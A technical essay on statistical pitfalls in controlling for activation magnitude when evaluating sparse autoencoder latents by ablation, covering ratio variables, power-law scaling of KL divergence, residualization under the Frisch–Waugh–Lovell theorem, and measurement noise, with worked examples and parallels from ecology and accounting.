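The coefficients have not changed, so γ is still the effect of x with m held constant. Simply correlating y/m with x/m gives a biased result because it leaves out the α·(1/m) term. In simulations for *Using Ratio Variables to Control for Population Size* (1986), Firebaugh and Gibbs found that the ratio method had looked inferior only because comparisons typically omitted one of its terms. With that term included, the ratio method can be the better choice if the errors in y grow in proportion to m, because dividing by m gives them the constant spread that ordinary regression assumes.

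Ratios can also be justified by theory, because some claims are about ratios. A teacher who wants to know whether tutoring raises the percentage of correct answers, for example, isn't dividing by the number of questions to control for it. *Ratio Variables in Aggregate Data Analysis* (1979) treats ratios that measure a concept separately from ratios used as controls, and finds ratios suitable as controls only under exceptional conditions. Firebaugh and Gibbs reject theoretical interest as a guide to when to use ratios, arguing that a properly specified ratio regression is a legitimate control whether or not the theory mentions a ratio.

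A regression on a ratio can mislead even when the theory is about the ratio itself. *The Ratio Problem* (Bartlett and Partnoy, 2020) studied Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the replacement value of its assets. Earlier work had found that Q rises with the share of the company that its managers own, peaks when they own about 40%, and then falls. Bartlett and Partnoy reproduced this curve in 15,672 observations with the usual denominator, book value. When they added the reciprocal of book value and the ownership terms divided by book value to the regression, the inverted U disappeared. The coefficient on squared ownership, which makes the curve turn down, shrank from −0.00026 to −0.00016 and was no longer significant.

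For latents, the theoretical ratio is the sensitivity s, the spread in the logits per unit of movement along a latent's direction. Theory therefore justifies dividing by the length of the movement. But the numerator of s is the spread in the logits, which is not what KL divergence measures.

### Power laws

The study of how an organism's traits change with its size is called allometry. Its standard model is a power law,

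y = c·m^b

where b is the allometric exponent. Dividing by size gives

y/m = c·m^(b−1)

which is free of size only when b = 1. Across mammals, for example, metabolic rate rises roughly as the 0.75 power of body mass. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another therefore uses about a tenth as much energy per kilogram, and a biologist who took energy per kilogram to be free of size would wrongly look for some further explanation of the difference. Packard and Boardman pressed this objection to ratios in physiology in 1988, in one of several disputes over ratios that Bartlett and Partnoy trace through zoology, ecology and the social sciences.

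If b is known, dividing by m^b removes size. Allison and colleagues mention two familiar cases. Body mass index divides weight by the square of height, and cardiologists divide the QT interval of a heartbeat by the square root of the time between beats. Sometimes the data support an ordinary ratio. Franz describes a study of recreational runners whose speed over 5 km was best predicted by

speed = 84.3 × (oxygen uptake)^1.01 / (body mass)^1.03

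Both exponents are close to one, so oxygen uptake per kilogram is a sensible predictor. The researchers fitted the exponents before deciding the ratio was appropriate.

Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line:

log y = log c + b·log m + error

The slope of an ordinary regression of log y on log m then estimates b. Biologists' main alternative to ratios uses the same regression and keeps the residual as a measure of relative size.

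The slope is misleading if the relation has an intercept on the original scale. For y = α + βm, the exponent at size m is βm/(α + βm), which changes with m. At the average weight of Tanner's young men, it is about 0.22, but the per-weight standard was based on an exponent of 1. Similarly, a small constant amount of numerical noise in KL divergence flattens the line for weakly active latents. A KL divergence of exactly zero also has no logarithm.

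Noise in m flattens the slope too. If a fifth of the variance in log m is measurement error, a true exponent of 2 will appear as 1.6. Dividing by m^1.6 then leaves a factor of m^0.4, so latents that differ fourfold in magnitude would still differ by a factor of 1.7 in the adjusted outcome.

A noisy denominator distorts a ratio most when it is close to zero. Franz notes that the ratio of two independent normal variables centred on zero has no mean or variance, and that averaging many such ratios is no more informative than taking one. Perturbation norms are always positive, so the problem is less severe in ablation data, but dividing the KL divergence also divides any error in it. With m² as the denominator, the same error counts 400 times as much at a norm of 0.5 as at a norm of 10.

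Dividing a latent's average KL divergence by its average squared norm gives a steadier result than averaging the token-by-token ratios, because a few weak activations can dominate that average.

If the metric and the outcome share a noisy denominator, the noise moves both in the same direction, which adds to their correlation. Firebaugh and Gibbs found in simulations that such errors can seriously distort the ratio method, but that they can distort estimates just as badly when size is kept as a separate regressor. In an ablation, the researcher knows the norm of each edit exactly, so the error comes from dividing by a different quantity, such as the latent's mean activation on another sample of text.

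### How KL divergence grows with the edit

Whether to divide KL divergence by the norm depends on its exponent, which follows from the definition of KL. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. An ablation changes the logit of each token v by δ_v, and the new probabilities p′ are

p′_v = p_v·exp(δ_v) / E[exp(δ)]

where E is an average over the vocabulary weighted by p. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

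KL = Σ p_v·log(p_v/p′_v) = log E[exp(δ)] − E[δ]

So far this is exact. For small changes, log E[exp(δ)] is approximately E[δ] + ½Var(δ), where the variance is also weighted by p. The two E[δ] terms cancel, leaving

KL ≈ ½Var(δ)

No term in the first power of δ survives, because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. If the later layers respond linearly to a small edit, every δ_v is proportional to the perturbation norm m, and the standard deviation of δ is m·s. It follows that

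KL ≈ ½m²s²  KL/m ≈ ½m·s²  KL/m² ≈ ½s²

The exponent is 2, so KL per unit norm still grows in proportion to the norm. Noël's most frequently active tenth of latents, as mentioned earlier, had a median norm 4.1 times that of the rarest tenth. If latents in both groups were equally sensitive, the approximation would predict these gaps between them:

| Outcome | Most frequent group relative to rarest |
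|---|---|
| KL | 16.8 |
| KL per unit norm | 4.1 |
| KL per squared norm | 1.0 |

Dividing KL by the norm once removes only half the gap on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the square root of KL by the norm works as well as dividing KL by the squared norm, and it gives a quantity proportional to s, the ratio the theory is about.

An ablation of zero length has exactly zero effect, but that doesn't justify dividing KL by the norm, because KL divergence rises from the origin along a curve. A straight line fitted to the part of the curve where the latents lie will have a negative intercept, so KL per unit norm will rise with m.

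The right power of the norm to divide by depends on the outcome. For a small edit, the change in a single logit or token probability is proportional to the norm, so dividing by the norm is correct. The top token changes only when the edit crosses a threshold, so no power of the norm corrects for magnitude in that case.

Delisle and Tan used cross-entropy, which at any one token changes in proportion to the norm and can fall as well as rise. When cross-entropy is averaged over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, these first-order changes cancel, and the average rise is exactly the KL divergence. The exponent for average cross-entropy is therefore close to 2 when the model's probabilities match the text, and closer to 1 when they don't.

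### Where the approximation fails

A full ablation can be too large for the squared relation. Suppose that a token has a probability of 0.5 and that an ablation lowers its logit by δ, leaving the others alone. The exact formula becomes

KL = log(0.5 + 0.5·exp(−δ)) + 0.5δ

Doubling δ from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies KL by 4.0, as the approximation predicts. The factor falls to 3.6 when δ doubles from 1 to 2, 3.1 from 2 to 4, and 2.5 from 4 to 8. Once the ablation has removed nearly all of the token's probability, KL grows almost in proportion to δ, so dividing by the norm would be about right for a very large edit of this kind.

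The exponent can also be larger than 2. If the token starts with a probability of 0.01 and the ablation raises its logit, doubling the increase from 2 to 4 multiplies KL by 9.3, because an unlikely token becomes a likely one.

These examples also assume that the logits change in proportion to the norm, but later layers can prevent this. For instance, most language models rescale the hidden state before each layer, so removing a large component also changes the relative size of everything that remains.

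A researcher can measure the exponent instead of assuming it by removing half of a latent's contribution and then all of it. If KL quadruples, the exponent is 2, and if it doubles, the exponent is 1. This compares each latent with itself, so differences in sensitivity between latents cannot affect the result. The researcher could also rescale the edits to have the same norm for every latent, which would remove the need to divide.

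### The exponent across latents

The slope of log KL on log m across many latents is a different number from the exponent within one latent. Under the squared relation, the slope across latents is

b = 2 + 2·cov(log s, log m)/var(log m)

The slope equals 2 only if sensitivity is unrelated to magnitude. If strongly active latents tend to lie along less sensitive directions, the slope will be below 2, even though doubling any one latent's activation would quadruple its effect.

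The 300 latents from the earlier example, whose metric correlates with log magnitude at 0.7, show what is at stake. Suppose that, before standardization, log KL had a standard deviation of 1.2 and log magnitude one of 0.6. Since the two correlate at 0.8, the slope across latents is 0.8 × 1.2/0.6, or 1.6. Dividing KL by m^k is the same as subtracting k·log m from log KL, which gives these correlations:

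| Outcome | Correlation with log magnitude | Correlation with metric |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| KL/m | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| KL/m^1.6 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| KL/m² | −0.32 | 0.00 |

A paper that divided the outcome by the norm could report a correlation of 0.52 between the metric and the adjusted outcome and describe it as controlled for magnitude, although the adjusted outcome still correlates with magnitude at 0.45. If the paper divided by the squared norm instead, the adjusted outcome would have no correlation with the metric.

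Which row to use depends on the claim. If the metric is supposed to identify directions to which the model is sensitive, and the squared relation holds, KL/m² is the right outcome and the metric fails. Its high-scoring latents are larger, and in these data the model is less sensitive to larger latents, which cancels any association between the metric and sensitivity among latents of the same size.

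For a claim about latents of equal magnitude, the slope of 1.6 is the right choice because it makes the adjusted outcome uncorrelated with log magnitude. The remaining correlation of 0.23 is smaller than the partial correlation of 0.33 because only the outcome has been adjusted, so the metric still contains variation that comes from magnitude.

Dividing the metric as well would bring back Pearson's problem. If the metric, KL and m are independent and have the same relative spread, the metric divided by m and KL divided by m² will still correlate at about 0.63. KL does depend on m, so the real figure would differ. But if a metric does not grow with magnitude, dividing it by m makes it depend on magnitude, so the division needs its own justification.

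When both variables are averages over tokens, the denominator that matches a latent's mean KL is its mean squared norm over the same tokens. Mean KL depends on the mean squared norm, which exceeds the square of the mean norm whenever the latent's activation varies. If two latents have the same mean activation and sensitivity, the one that fires more unevenly will therefore have the larger mean KL.

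### Noël's reversal

In Noël's study, dividing by the norm changed a conclusion. He asked whether the rarest latents in a trained SAE matter more to the model's output than comparable latents in a random one. He took the rare latents from the lowest tenth by activation frequency and compared them with frequency-matched latents from an untrained SAE with random directions. One group had 40 latents and the other had 35.

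He compared the groups with the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which pairs each latent in one group with each latent in the other (1,400 pairs here), computes the ratio of effects in each pair, and takes the median of those ratios. A value above one means the trained SAE's rare latents have larger effects.

| Outcome | Median ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw KL | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 | 0.039 |
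| KL per unit norm | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 | 0.011 |

The rare latents do significantly worse than random ones on raw KL, but significantly better per unit norm. Noël concludes that failing to normalize by the size of the intervention can give a comparison the wrong sign.

The reversal also shows that matching the groups on frequency did not match them on magnitude. Noël does not report the two groups' norms, but the two ratios let us estimate their relative size. Dividing by the norm raised the ratio from 0.683 to 1.687, so the rare latents' edits must typically have been about 0.40 times as long (0.683/1.687) as those in the random SAE. This is an approximation because the median of a set of quotients does not generally equal the quotient of their medians.

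Dividing KL by the norm removes the effect of edit size only if KL grows in proportion to the norm. If KL grows with the square of the norm, the ratio of 1.687 still understates the effect of the rare latents, because their edits were shorter. Dividing by 0.40 again gives a ratio of about 4.2 for KL per squared norm. Noël's adjustment would then be in the right direction but understate the difference by a factor of about 2.5.

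The choice of exponent affects the size of the adjusted ratio more than it affects whether the ratio is above or below one. For an exponent of b, the adjusted ratio is approximately 0.683 × 2.47^b, which exceeds one whenever b is greater than about 0.42. The squared relation has an exponent of 2, and even the very large logit changes in the example above gave an exponent of more than 1. An exponent below 0.42 would require the later layers to damp large edits heavily.

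This is possible because the longer edits in this comparison were also in random directions, and a trained network might respond to those differently. The same exponent may therefore not fit both groups. Halving the size of the ablations in each group would show whether it does.

The samples are also small, and the raw interval comes close to one. Noël warns that any effect found on a single evaluation corpus is provisional, after several of his significant and replicated findings disappeared on a larger corpus. The reversal is good evidence that normalization can determine a result, since nothing else differed between the two calculations, but it is weaker evidence about rare latents in general.

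The raw figure, 0.683, is still useful as an estimate of how much the output changes when the model loses a rare latent. The change is small partly because the latent activates weakly. An engineer deciding which latents can be removed safely would want this figure. A researcher asking whether rare latents point in directions that the model's output is sensitive to would want KL per squared norm, after checking that KL grows as the square of the edit's size. If it does, KL per unit norm suits neither purpose.

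## Removing magnitude by regression

Dividing the 300 latents' KL divergence by m^1.6 already adjusted the outcome for magnitude by regression, but not the metric. The exponent was the slope of log KL on log magnitude, so the division left the residual from that line. A researcher can regress magnitude out of the metric, the outcome or both, and these choices give different results.

### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

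The direct way to control for magnitude is to include it in the regression:

y = β₀ + βx + γm + e

Here β is the slope of the outcome on the metric at a fixed magnitude. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors, which makes e uncorrelated with both x and m. According to the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, three smaller regressions give exactly the same β:

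1. Regress the metric on magnitude and keep the residual x̃.
2. Regress the outcome on magnitude and keep the residual ỹ.
3. Regress ỹ on x̃.

The slope in the third step is β, and the correlation between the two residuals is the partial correlation. The theorem is named after a 1933 paper by Frisch and Waugh and a 1963 generalization by Lovell, but statisticians have known the result since 1907 (Ding, 2020, *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*). Ding stresses that the theorem is pure linear algebra and needs no assumptions about how the data arose. The two calculations therefore agree even when a straight line is the wrong model for both.

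With one control, the proof takes a few lines. Measure every variable from its mean, so that the constants drop out, and write the metric as x = λm + x̃, where λ is the slope of the metric on magnitude. Substituting this into the regression gives

y = βx̃ + (γ + βλ)m + e

Neither x̃ nor e correlates with m, so the bracket must be the slope of y on m alone. Subtracting that term leaves

ỹ = βx̃ + e

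Since e is also uncorrelated with x̃, regressing ỹ on x̃ gives β. It also leaves the same errors e as the full regression, which matters for the standard errors.

In the 300 latents, the slope of the metric on magnitude is 0.7 and the slope of the outcome on magnitude is 0.8. A latent one standard deviation above the mean in magnitude therefore has an expected score of 0.7 and an expected log ablation effect of 0.8. If its actual values are 1.2 and 1.1, its residuals are 0.5 and 0.3. Across all 300 latents, the residuals have variances of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and their covariance is 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14. Therefore

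β = 0.14/0.51 = 0.275

partial correlation = 0.14/√(0.51 × 0.36) = 0.327

If log KL has a standard deviation of 1.2, as before, a latent that scores one standard deviation higher than another of the same magnitude has a 39% larger ablation effect on average. Without controlling for magnitude, the difference would be 132%.

Including log magnitude in the regression also makes the choice of exponent irrelevant, because dividing KL by m^k lowers the coefficient on log magnitude by k and leaves the metric's coefficient unchanged. The metric had no correlation with KL/m² in the earlier table, but regressing log(KL/m²) on the metric and log magnitude would give the same positive slope on the metric as regressing log KL on them. The results differ because the correlation compares latents of different magnitudes, while the slope compares latents of the same magnitude.

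### Residualizing only one side

The second equation in the proof shows that step 2 is optional. The term in m is uncorrelated with x̃, so regressing the raw outcome on x̃ also returns β. Ding describes this as another known form of the theorem.

Step 1 is essential. If a researcher residualizes only the outcome and regresses it on the raw metric, the covariance is still β times the variance of x̃, but least squares divides it by the variance of x. The slope becomes

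β·[1 − r(x,m)²]

For the 300 latents this is 0.275 × 0.51 = 0.14, about half the correct value. The correlation shrinks by the square root of the same factor, from 0.327 to 0.233. The part of the raw metric that tracks magnitude cannot correlate with an outcome from which magnitude has been removed, so it only weakens the measured relation.

| Residualized variable | Slope | Reported standard error | t | Correlation |
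|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.700 | 0.041 | 16.9 | 0.700 |
| Both | 0.275 | 0.046 | 6.0 | 0.327 |
| Metric only | 0.275 | 0.080 | 3.5 | 0.196 |
| Outcome only | 0.140 | 0.034 | 4.1 | 0.233 |

Residualizing only the metric gives the right slope, but the resulting correlation of 0.196 is a semipartial correlation, not a partial one. Its square, 0.038, is the share of the outcome's total variance that the metric explains beyond magnitude in these data. The squared partial correlation, 0.107, is the share that the metric explains of the variance magnitude left unexplained. It is nearly three times as large because magnitude already explains 64% of the total variance, so a paper should say which one it reports.

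With a single metric and a single control, residualizing only the outcome can't create an effect. The factor 1 − r(x,m)² lies between zero and one, so the slope keeps its sign and is zero when β is zero. The test is too strict, because when β is zero and the metric correlates with magnitude at 0.7, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive in only about 0.6% of samples.

Residualizing only the outcome can cause researchers to miss real effects, especially for the metrics that most need the control. Suppose a metric correlates with magnitude at 0.9 and has a partial correlation of 0.3 with the outcome across 100 latents. Regressing the outcome on both the metric and magnitude gives p ≈ 0.003 for the metric. Residualizing only the outcome multiplies the metric's slope by 0.19 and gives p ≈ 0.19, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that magnitude explains the metric's success.

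This protection against false positives disappears when the second regression contains another variable. Suppose the metric and activation frequency are uncorrelated with each other, but each has a correlation of 0.6 with magnitude. At equal magnitude, frequency raises the outcome by 0.5 and the metric has no effect. If a researcher residualizes the outcome on magnitude, then regresses the residual on the raw metric and frequency, the coefficients are 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 for frequency and −0.5 × 0.36 = −0.18 for the metric. With 300 latents and a standardized outcome, the standard error is at most 0.06, so the metric would appear to have a significant negative effect. A full regression on all three variables would correctly give the metric a coefficient of zero.

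The false effect arises because the first step removed from the outcome the part of frequency that tracks magnitude, but the second step used frequency with that part still included. The metric also tracks magnitude, so its coefficient compensates for the mismatch.

Accounting researchers have often made this mistake. They regress a company's accruals on the variables that should determine them, treat the residual as a sign that managers manipulated earnings, and then regress the residual on possible causes. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, showed that the usual version of this procedure biases coefficients and standard errors and can produce false positives and false negatives. The bias depends on the correlations between the explanatory variables. They illustrated it in four common research settings and found it significant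 in many of them.

When an effect exists, the two-step procedure can give a significant result more often than the one-step procedure. In a simulation based on that paper, Masschelein's *Generated Independent* found a significant effect in 21% of samples with two steps and 17.3% with one. The higher rate doesn't favor the two-step test, because the coefficient it tests is biased.

### Standard errors and plots

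When a researcher residualizes only the metric, the slope is correct but the reported standard error is not. The variation in y that magnitude explains is still there, so it becomes part of the error in the regression on x̃. In the 300 latents, this raises the standard error from 0.046 to 0.080. The larger standard error makes the test more conservative here, but most of the precision gained by knowing the magnitudes is lost.

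Residualizing both sides leaves the right errors but a slightly wrong count of the degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. Software that receives x̃ and ỹ as if they were raw data does not subtract the coefficients from the first two regressions. With k controls, one metric and an intercept in every regression, the correct standard error is

SE(full) = SE(residuals) × √[(n − 2)/(n − k − 2)]

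Ding checked this on data for 74 cars, regressing price on weight while controlling for engine displacement. The slope on weight was 1.823 in both the full regression and the regression on residuals. The standard errors were 0.8498 and 0.8439, respectively, a ratio of exactly √(72/71).

For 300 latents, the correction is about 0.2% with one control and nearly 10% with 50. Robust standard errors, which allow the errors to be larger for some latents than others, are the same in both regressions if they are used in their original form. Ding warns that this is a drawback with many controls, because the original form doesn't correct for them. The basic form of clustered standard errors, which a researcher would need if the latents came in related groups, such as several SAEs or layers, is also the same in both regressions.

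Running the full regression avoids all of these problems, but residuals are still the best way to plot the result. Moya-Laraño and Corcobado (2008, *Plotting partial correlation and regression in ecological studies*) recommend plotting ỹ against x̃, because the line through the points has slope β and the scatter around it shows the partial correlation, but they advise against using the residuals for the test itself. Of the 74 ecology papers they examined that used multiple regression, 17.6% plotted the outcome against the raw predictor, which can show a slope of the wrong size or sign. Only one paper used a plot that removed the other variables.

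The partial residual plot looks similar, but it has the raw predictor on the horizontal axis and the residuals plus the predictor's fitted effect on the vertical axis. Its slope is correct, but its scatter is too small. In Moya-Laraño and Corcobado's example of 337 lizards, jaw length and body length correlated at 0.98. Jaw length had a partial correlation of 0.36 with body mass, but the points in the partial residual plot correlated at 0.90. If a metric were closely tied to magnitude, a reader of this plot would greatly overestimate the evidence for it.

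### The dispute over residuals in ecology

Ecologists met these problems while measuring body condition, roughly how much energy an animal has in reserve. They cannot weigh the fat of a living bird, so they regress body mass on body length and treat the residual as a measure of fatness. They consider a bird to be in good condition if it is heavier than expected for its length. Biologists have used the same procedure to compare brain sizes between animals of different sizes.

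Many ecologists then used the residuals as data. García-Berthou, in *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001), found that 8% of the 1999 papers in the *Journal of Animal Ecology*, and 2% of those in *Ecology*, compared groups by testing residuals. He recommended analysis of covariance instead, which regresses the outcome on size and group membership together. His statistical objections were that the residual method uses the wrong slope for size, overstates the degrees of freedom, relies on an unchecked assumption that the slope is the same in every group, and produces residuals that violate the test's assumptions.

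The first objection describes the same error as residualizing only the outcome, since group membership is a predictor with two values. Suppose trained latents are compared with random ones, in groups of equal size, and the groups' average log magnitudes differ by two within-group standard deviations. Group membership then correlates with log magnitude at 0.71. Fitting one line to all the latents and comparing the average residuals recovers only half of the true difference at equal magnitude, because the line's slope absorbs some of the difference between the groups. According to *ANORES versus ANCOVA*, a statistics note from the MRC CBU in Cambridge, Maxwell made the related point in 1985 that the test on residuals is more conservative than analysis of covariance, by an amount that depends on how much the slope within groups differs from the slope across all the data.

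*On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology* (Freckleton, 2002) extended the criticism from groups to continuous predictors. When predictors correlate, as they usually do in ecological data, regressing residuals on a second predictor gives biased estimates of its effect. Multiple regression gives the estimates that the residual method is supposed to give. Darlington and Smulders had criticized the practice in 2001, and Moya-Laraño and Corcobado cite all three papers for the warning that tests on residuals miss real effects too often.

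These arguments rule out using residuals as a shortcut to a significance test, but they do not show that a residual is a bad measure of condition. In 2005, Schulte-Hostedde and colleagues argued that a residual index can be valid if researchers check it against the quantity it stands for, such as an animal's measured fat.

A magnitude-adjusted metric has to be checked against the quantity it is supposed to measure. Peig and Green (2009), in *New perspectives for estimating body condition from mass/length data*, objected that studies of small mammals and starlings had claimed to validate the residual method by comparing it with the absolute size of the animals' energy reserves. A large animal can carry more fat than a small one without being fatter for its size. Similarly, if a magnitude-adjusted metric for latents is supposed to measure the sensitivity s, its correlation with raw KL divergence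 is a poor test.

Adjusting a measure for size does not always make it a better predictor. *Evaluating the validity of using unverified indices of body condition* (Schamber, Esler and Flint, 2009) compared common indices with measured fat and protein in five species of waterfowl. No index that accounted for body size predicted total protein more precisely than body mass alone. Some predicted fat better, but r² never rose by more than 0.13, the best index differed between species, and in many cases the adjustment made the fit worse. Researchers should likewise test whether a residualized interpretability score predicts the intended outcome better than the raw score or magnitude alone.

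Forstmeier (2011) also objects that residuals are uncorrelated only with the particular measure of size used in the regression, so their apparent independence from size is an illusion. Measurement error causes part of this problem, as the next section discusses, but the problem also arises when every measurement is exact. For example, if a metric correlates with a latent's mean activation at 0.7 and with its peak activation at 0.8, and the two activations correlate at 0.8, then residualizing the metric on mean activation removes its correlation with the mean but leaves a correlation of 0.34 with the peak. The residualized metric can therefore be called independent of mean activation, but not of magnitude in general.

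Forstmeier adds that some remaining correlation with size may be desirable. Body fat as a percentage of body mass should still rise with mass, since a person who weighs 300 kg is fatter than one of the same height who weighs 40 kg. Removing this correlation would make the percentage a worse measure of fatness.

### What residualizing the metric does not do

Psycholinguists residualize predictors for a different reason. The predictors they use to study what makes words or sentences slow to process are often strongly correlated. *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does* (Wurm and Fisicaro, 2014) found at least a dozen papers published in three leading journals in 2012 that residualized one predictor on another to address this. The researchers variously said that residualizing ensured a "true effect" or corrected the predictor for the influence of other predictors.

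Wurm and Fisicaro tested the procedure on ten people's reading times for seven sentences. Their predictors were the number of words and the number of new arguments, which are roughly the people and things that a sentence introduces. The two predictors correlated at 0.696. In a regression with both, each extra word added 0.317 seconds and each new argument added 0.664 seconds, though the effect of new arguments was not significant. They then replaced the word count with the residual from regressing it on the number of new arguments. The slope for words was still 0.317, with the same standard error.

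The slope that changed was the one for new arguments, the variable they had not adjusted. It rose to 1.512, the same as when new arguments was the only predictor, and its standard error fell from 0.424 to 0.305. Because the adjusted word count kept only the part unrelated to new arguments, the regression attributed all the variation that the two predictors shared to new arguments.

The same would happen with the 300 latents. In a regression on the raw metric and magnitude, magnitude has a slope of 0.61. If the researcher replaces the raw metric with the residualized one and keeps magnitude, magnitude's slope rises to 0.80 and its standard error falls from 0.046 to 0.033, while the metric's slope stays at 0.275. The result for the metric is right, but anyone who compares the two slopes will overrate magnitude.

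Residualizing the metric therefore cannot serve as a robustness check on a regression that already contains magnitude. Wurm and Fisicaro quote a study in which one predictor had an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.005. Its author residualized the predictor on three others "to ensure a true effect" and obtained the same effect and standard error, as would have happened with any data.

Regressing the metric and magnitude on each other and using both sets of residuals does not separate them either. The residuals correlate as strongly as the original variables but with the opposite sign, so the correlation for the 300 latents would be −0.7.

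A residualized metric sometimes has the opposite sign from the raw one, and researchers may blame residualization for the change. In one of the studies that Wurm and Fisicaro discuss, a predictor had slopes of −0.27, −0.28 and 0.00 in three age groups when it was alone in the regression. With a second predictor in the regression, the slopes were 0.28, 0.17 and 0.60. The original researchers called this a quirk of residualization, but a regression on the raw predictors would have given the same slopes. For the 300 latents, the sign changes if the metric's correlation with the ablation effect is below 0.56, the product of its correlation with magnitude (0.7) and magnitude's correlation with the effect (0.8). A metric with a correlation of 0.5 would have a slope of −0.12 at equal magnitude, because it predicts the effect less well than its correlation with magnitude alone would imply.

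The residual is a different variable from the original metric and needs its own interpretation. Wurm and Fisicaro repeat an example in which taller basketball players get more rebounds, but not once the regression controls for weight. It is hard to say what height without weight would mean for a real player. Similarly, a latent's residualized score can only be interpreted in terms of the regression that produced it. The latent with a raw score of 1.2 had a residual of 0.5 because the slope on magnitude was 0.7. In another SAE where the slope was 0.3, a latent with the same score and magnitude would have a residual of 0.9.

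### An index adjusted for input length

*CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explicitly uses a residual as an index. Its aim was to choose mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Chen, Jiao and colleagues scored each problem by how strongly it activated certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

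They first identified 46 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B whose removal harmed the model's predictions on hard problems more than its effect on simple arithmetic would suggest. For each problem, they measured the length of each of these heads' output vectors at every token, took each head's maximum, and averaged the 46 maxima. The size variable is the number of tokens, n. A longer problem gives every head more chances to reach a high maximum, and the raw score had a correlation of 0.568 with n. Problem length also predicted how often the model solved a problem, so selecting by the raw score could have meant selecting by length or difficulty.

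They therefore regressed the score on log n across 17,186 problems and kept the residual. Its correlation with n was 0.013. They also tried two other functions of length:

| Term in the regression | Variance explained | Residual's correlation with n | Residual's correlation with log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 32.2% | 0.000 | 0.056 |
| √n | 34.1% | −0.010 | 0.011 |
| log n | 34.4% | 0.013 | 0.000 |

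The exact zeros are a property of least squares. The squared errors are smallest at the slope where the errors no longer correlate with the predictor, because any remaining correlation would mean that a different slope could reduce them further. Chen, Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the zero for log n holds by construction. The 0.013 for n is nearly as automatic, because n and log n rise together. It shows only that regressing on log n left little linear relation with n.

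The fall in correlation from 0.568 to 0.013 confirms that the adjustment ran correctly, but it is no evidence that the score measures reasoning. A column of random numbers would pass the same check, and so would a score from a broken script if it were first regressed on log n. A near-zero correlation would be more informative if the researchers had fitted the line on one pool of problems and applied it unchanged to another.

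Scores can still depend on length in other ways when the correlation is zero. If scores varied more among short problems than among long ones, short problems would fill both ends of the ranking even with zero correlation. Chen, Jiao and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring the overlap between the top tenth of scores and the longest tenth of problems. They used the Jaccard index, the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. The index fell from 0.286 to 0.057, with 0.053 expected by chance. This is useful evidence about the top tenth, but the gains they report come from training on the bottom tenth. Choosing between n, √n and log n made little difference to which problems were in the bottom tenth, with overlaps of 0.740 to 0.891.

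Only the training runs can validate the score. Models trained on the bottom tenth of problems outperformed models trained on random problems by 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K (a test of school arithmetic), 2.9 on Minerva Math and 1.6 on OlympiadBench. These are averages over five runs, and one run contributed much of the gain. Without that run, the advantage on GSM8K falls to 1.0 point.

The evidence that these particular heads matter is weaker. As a control, Chen, Jiao and colleagues scored the problems with 46 randomly chosen heads and trained on the top tenth. Those models averaged 85.65% on GSM8K, against 84.26% for the top tenth under the selected heads. They argue that the selected heads gave more consistent results, with a standard deviation of 0.64 between runs against 2.72, but their bottom-tenth models had a standard deviation of 2.48. Training on the bottom tenth under random heads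 would have been a better control for their main result.

### When residualization is valid

For a claim about latents of equal magnitude, residualization is valid when it gives the same slope for the metric as the full regression. This requires residualizing the metric, though not necessarily the outcome, and using the same latents at every step. If a researcher fits the line on all 16,384 latents in an SAE but tests the residuals on a sample of 300, the residuals will usually correlate with magnitude in that sample, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the slopes match. Dropping weak latents after fitting the line causes the same problem.

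Several controls have to enter the first regression together. If a researcher residualizes the metric on magnitude and then residualizes the result on frequency, the second step subtracts a multiple of frequency. When frequency correlates with magnitude, this can bring back some of the relation that the first step removed. Partial rank correlations, which Carmichael used, require ranking the variables before residualizing them. Ranking the residuals instead gives a different statistic, because residuals that do not correlate with magnitude can have ranks that do.

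The adjustment also needs a reasonably accurate measure of magnitude and a line of the right shape. Even then, β is a single slope for all latents. Cho and colleagues found that the difference between word-specific latents and their matched controls grew with activation, and a single slope would average over such a pattern. The direct counterpart of García-Berthou's test for equal slopes between groups is to add the product of the metric and magnitude to the regression and test whether its coefficient differs from zero.

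Magnitude may still be the wrong variable to control for. If it is a mediator or a collider, residualization answers the wrong causal question even when done correctly.

A researcher who uses the residual as an index, as *CircuitLens* does, still has to show that it predicts something that was not used to fit it, and compare its predictions with those of the raw metric and the size variable alone. The index's lack of correlation with the size variable is not evidence of success, because the regression would remove that correlation from any metric.

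## How adjustment fails when magnitude is measured or modelled badly

Residualization removes only what a regression on the measured magnitude can explain. If the measurement is noisy or the regression has the wrong shape, some of the true magnitude stays in both residuals. The residuals then correlate even if the metric and the ablation effect have nothing else in common, so a metric can appear to pass the test when it should fail.

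### Noise in the control

Suppose that true magnitude explains the entire relation between a metric and the ablation effect. It correlates with the metric at 0.7 and with the effect at 0.8, so the metric and the effect correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and their partial correlation is zero. The researcher, however, estimates each latent's magnitude from a small sample of text, and the estimate has a reliability of 0.7. This means that 70% of its variance across latents is real and 30% is sampling error. The error multiplies both correlations with magnitude by √0.7, or 0.837:

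r(x,m) = 0.586  r(y,m) = 0.669

The correlation between the metric and the effect is still 0.56, so the partial correlation is

(0.56 − 0.586 × 0.669) / √[(1 − 0.586²)(1 − 0.669²)] = 0.168/0.602 = 0.28

With 300 latents, the adjusted test gives a t of about 5 and a p-value of about one in a million, even though the metric has no relation to the effect at equal true magnitude.

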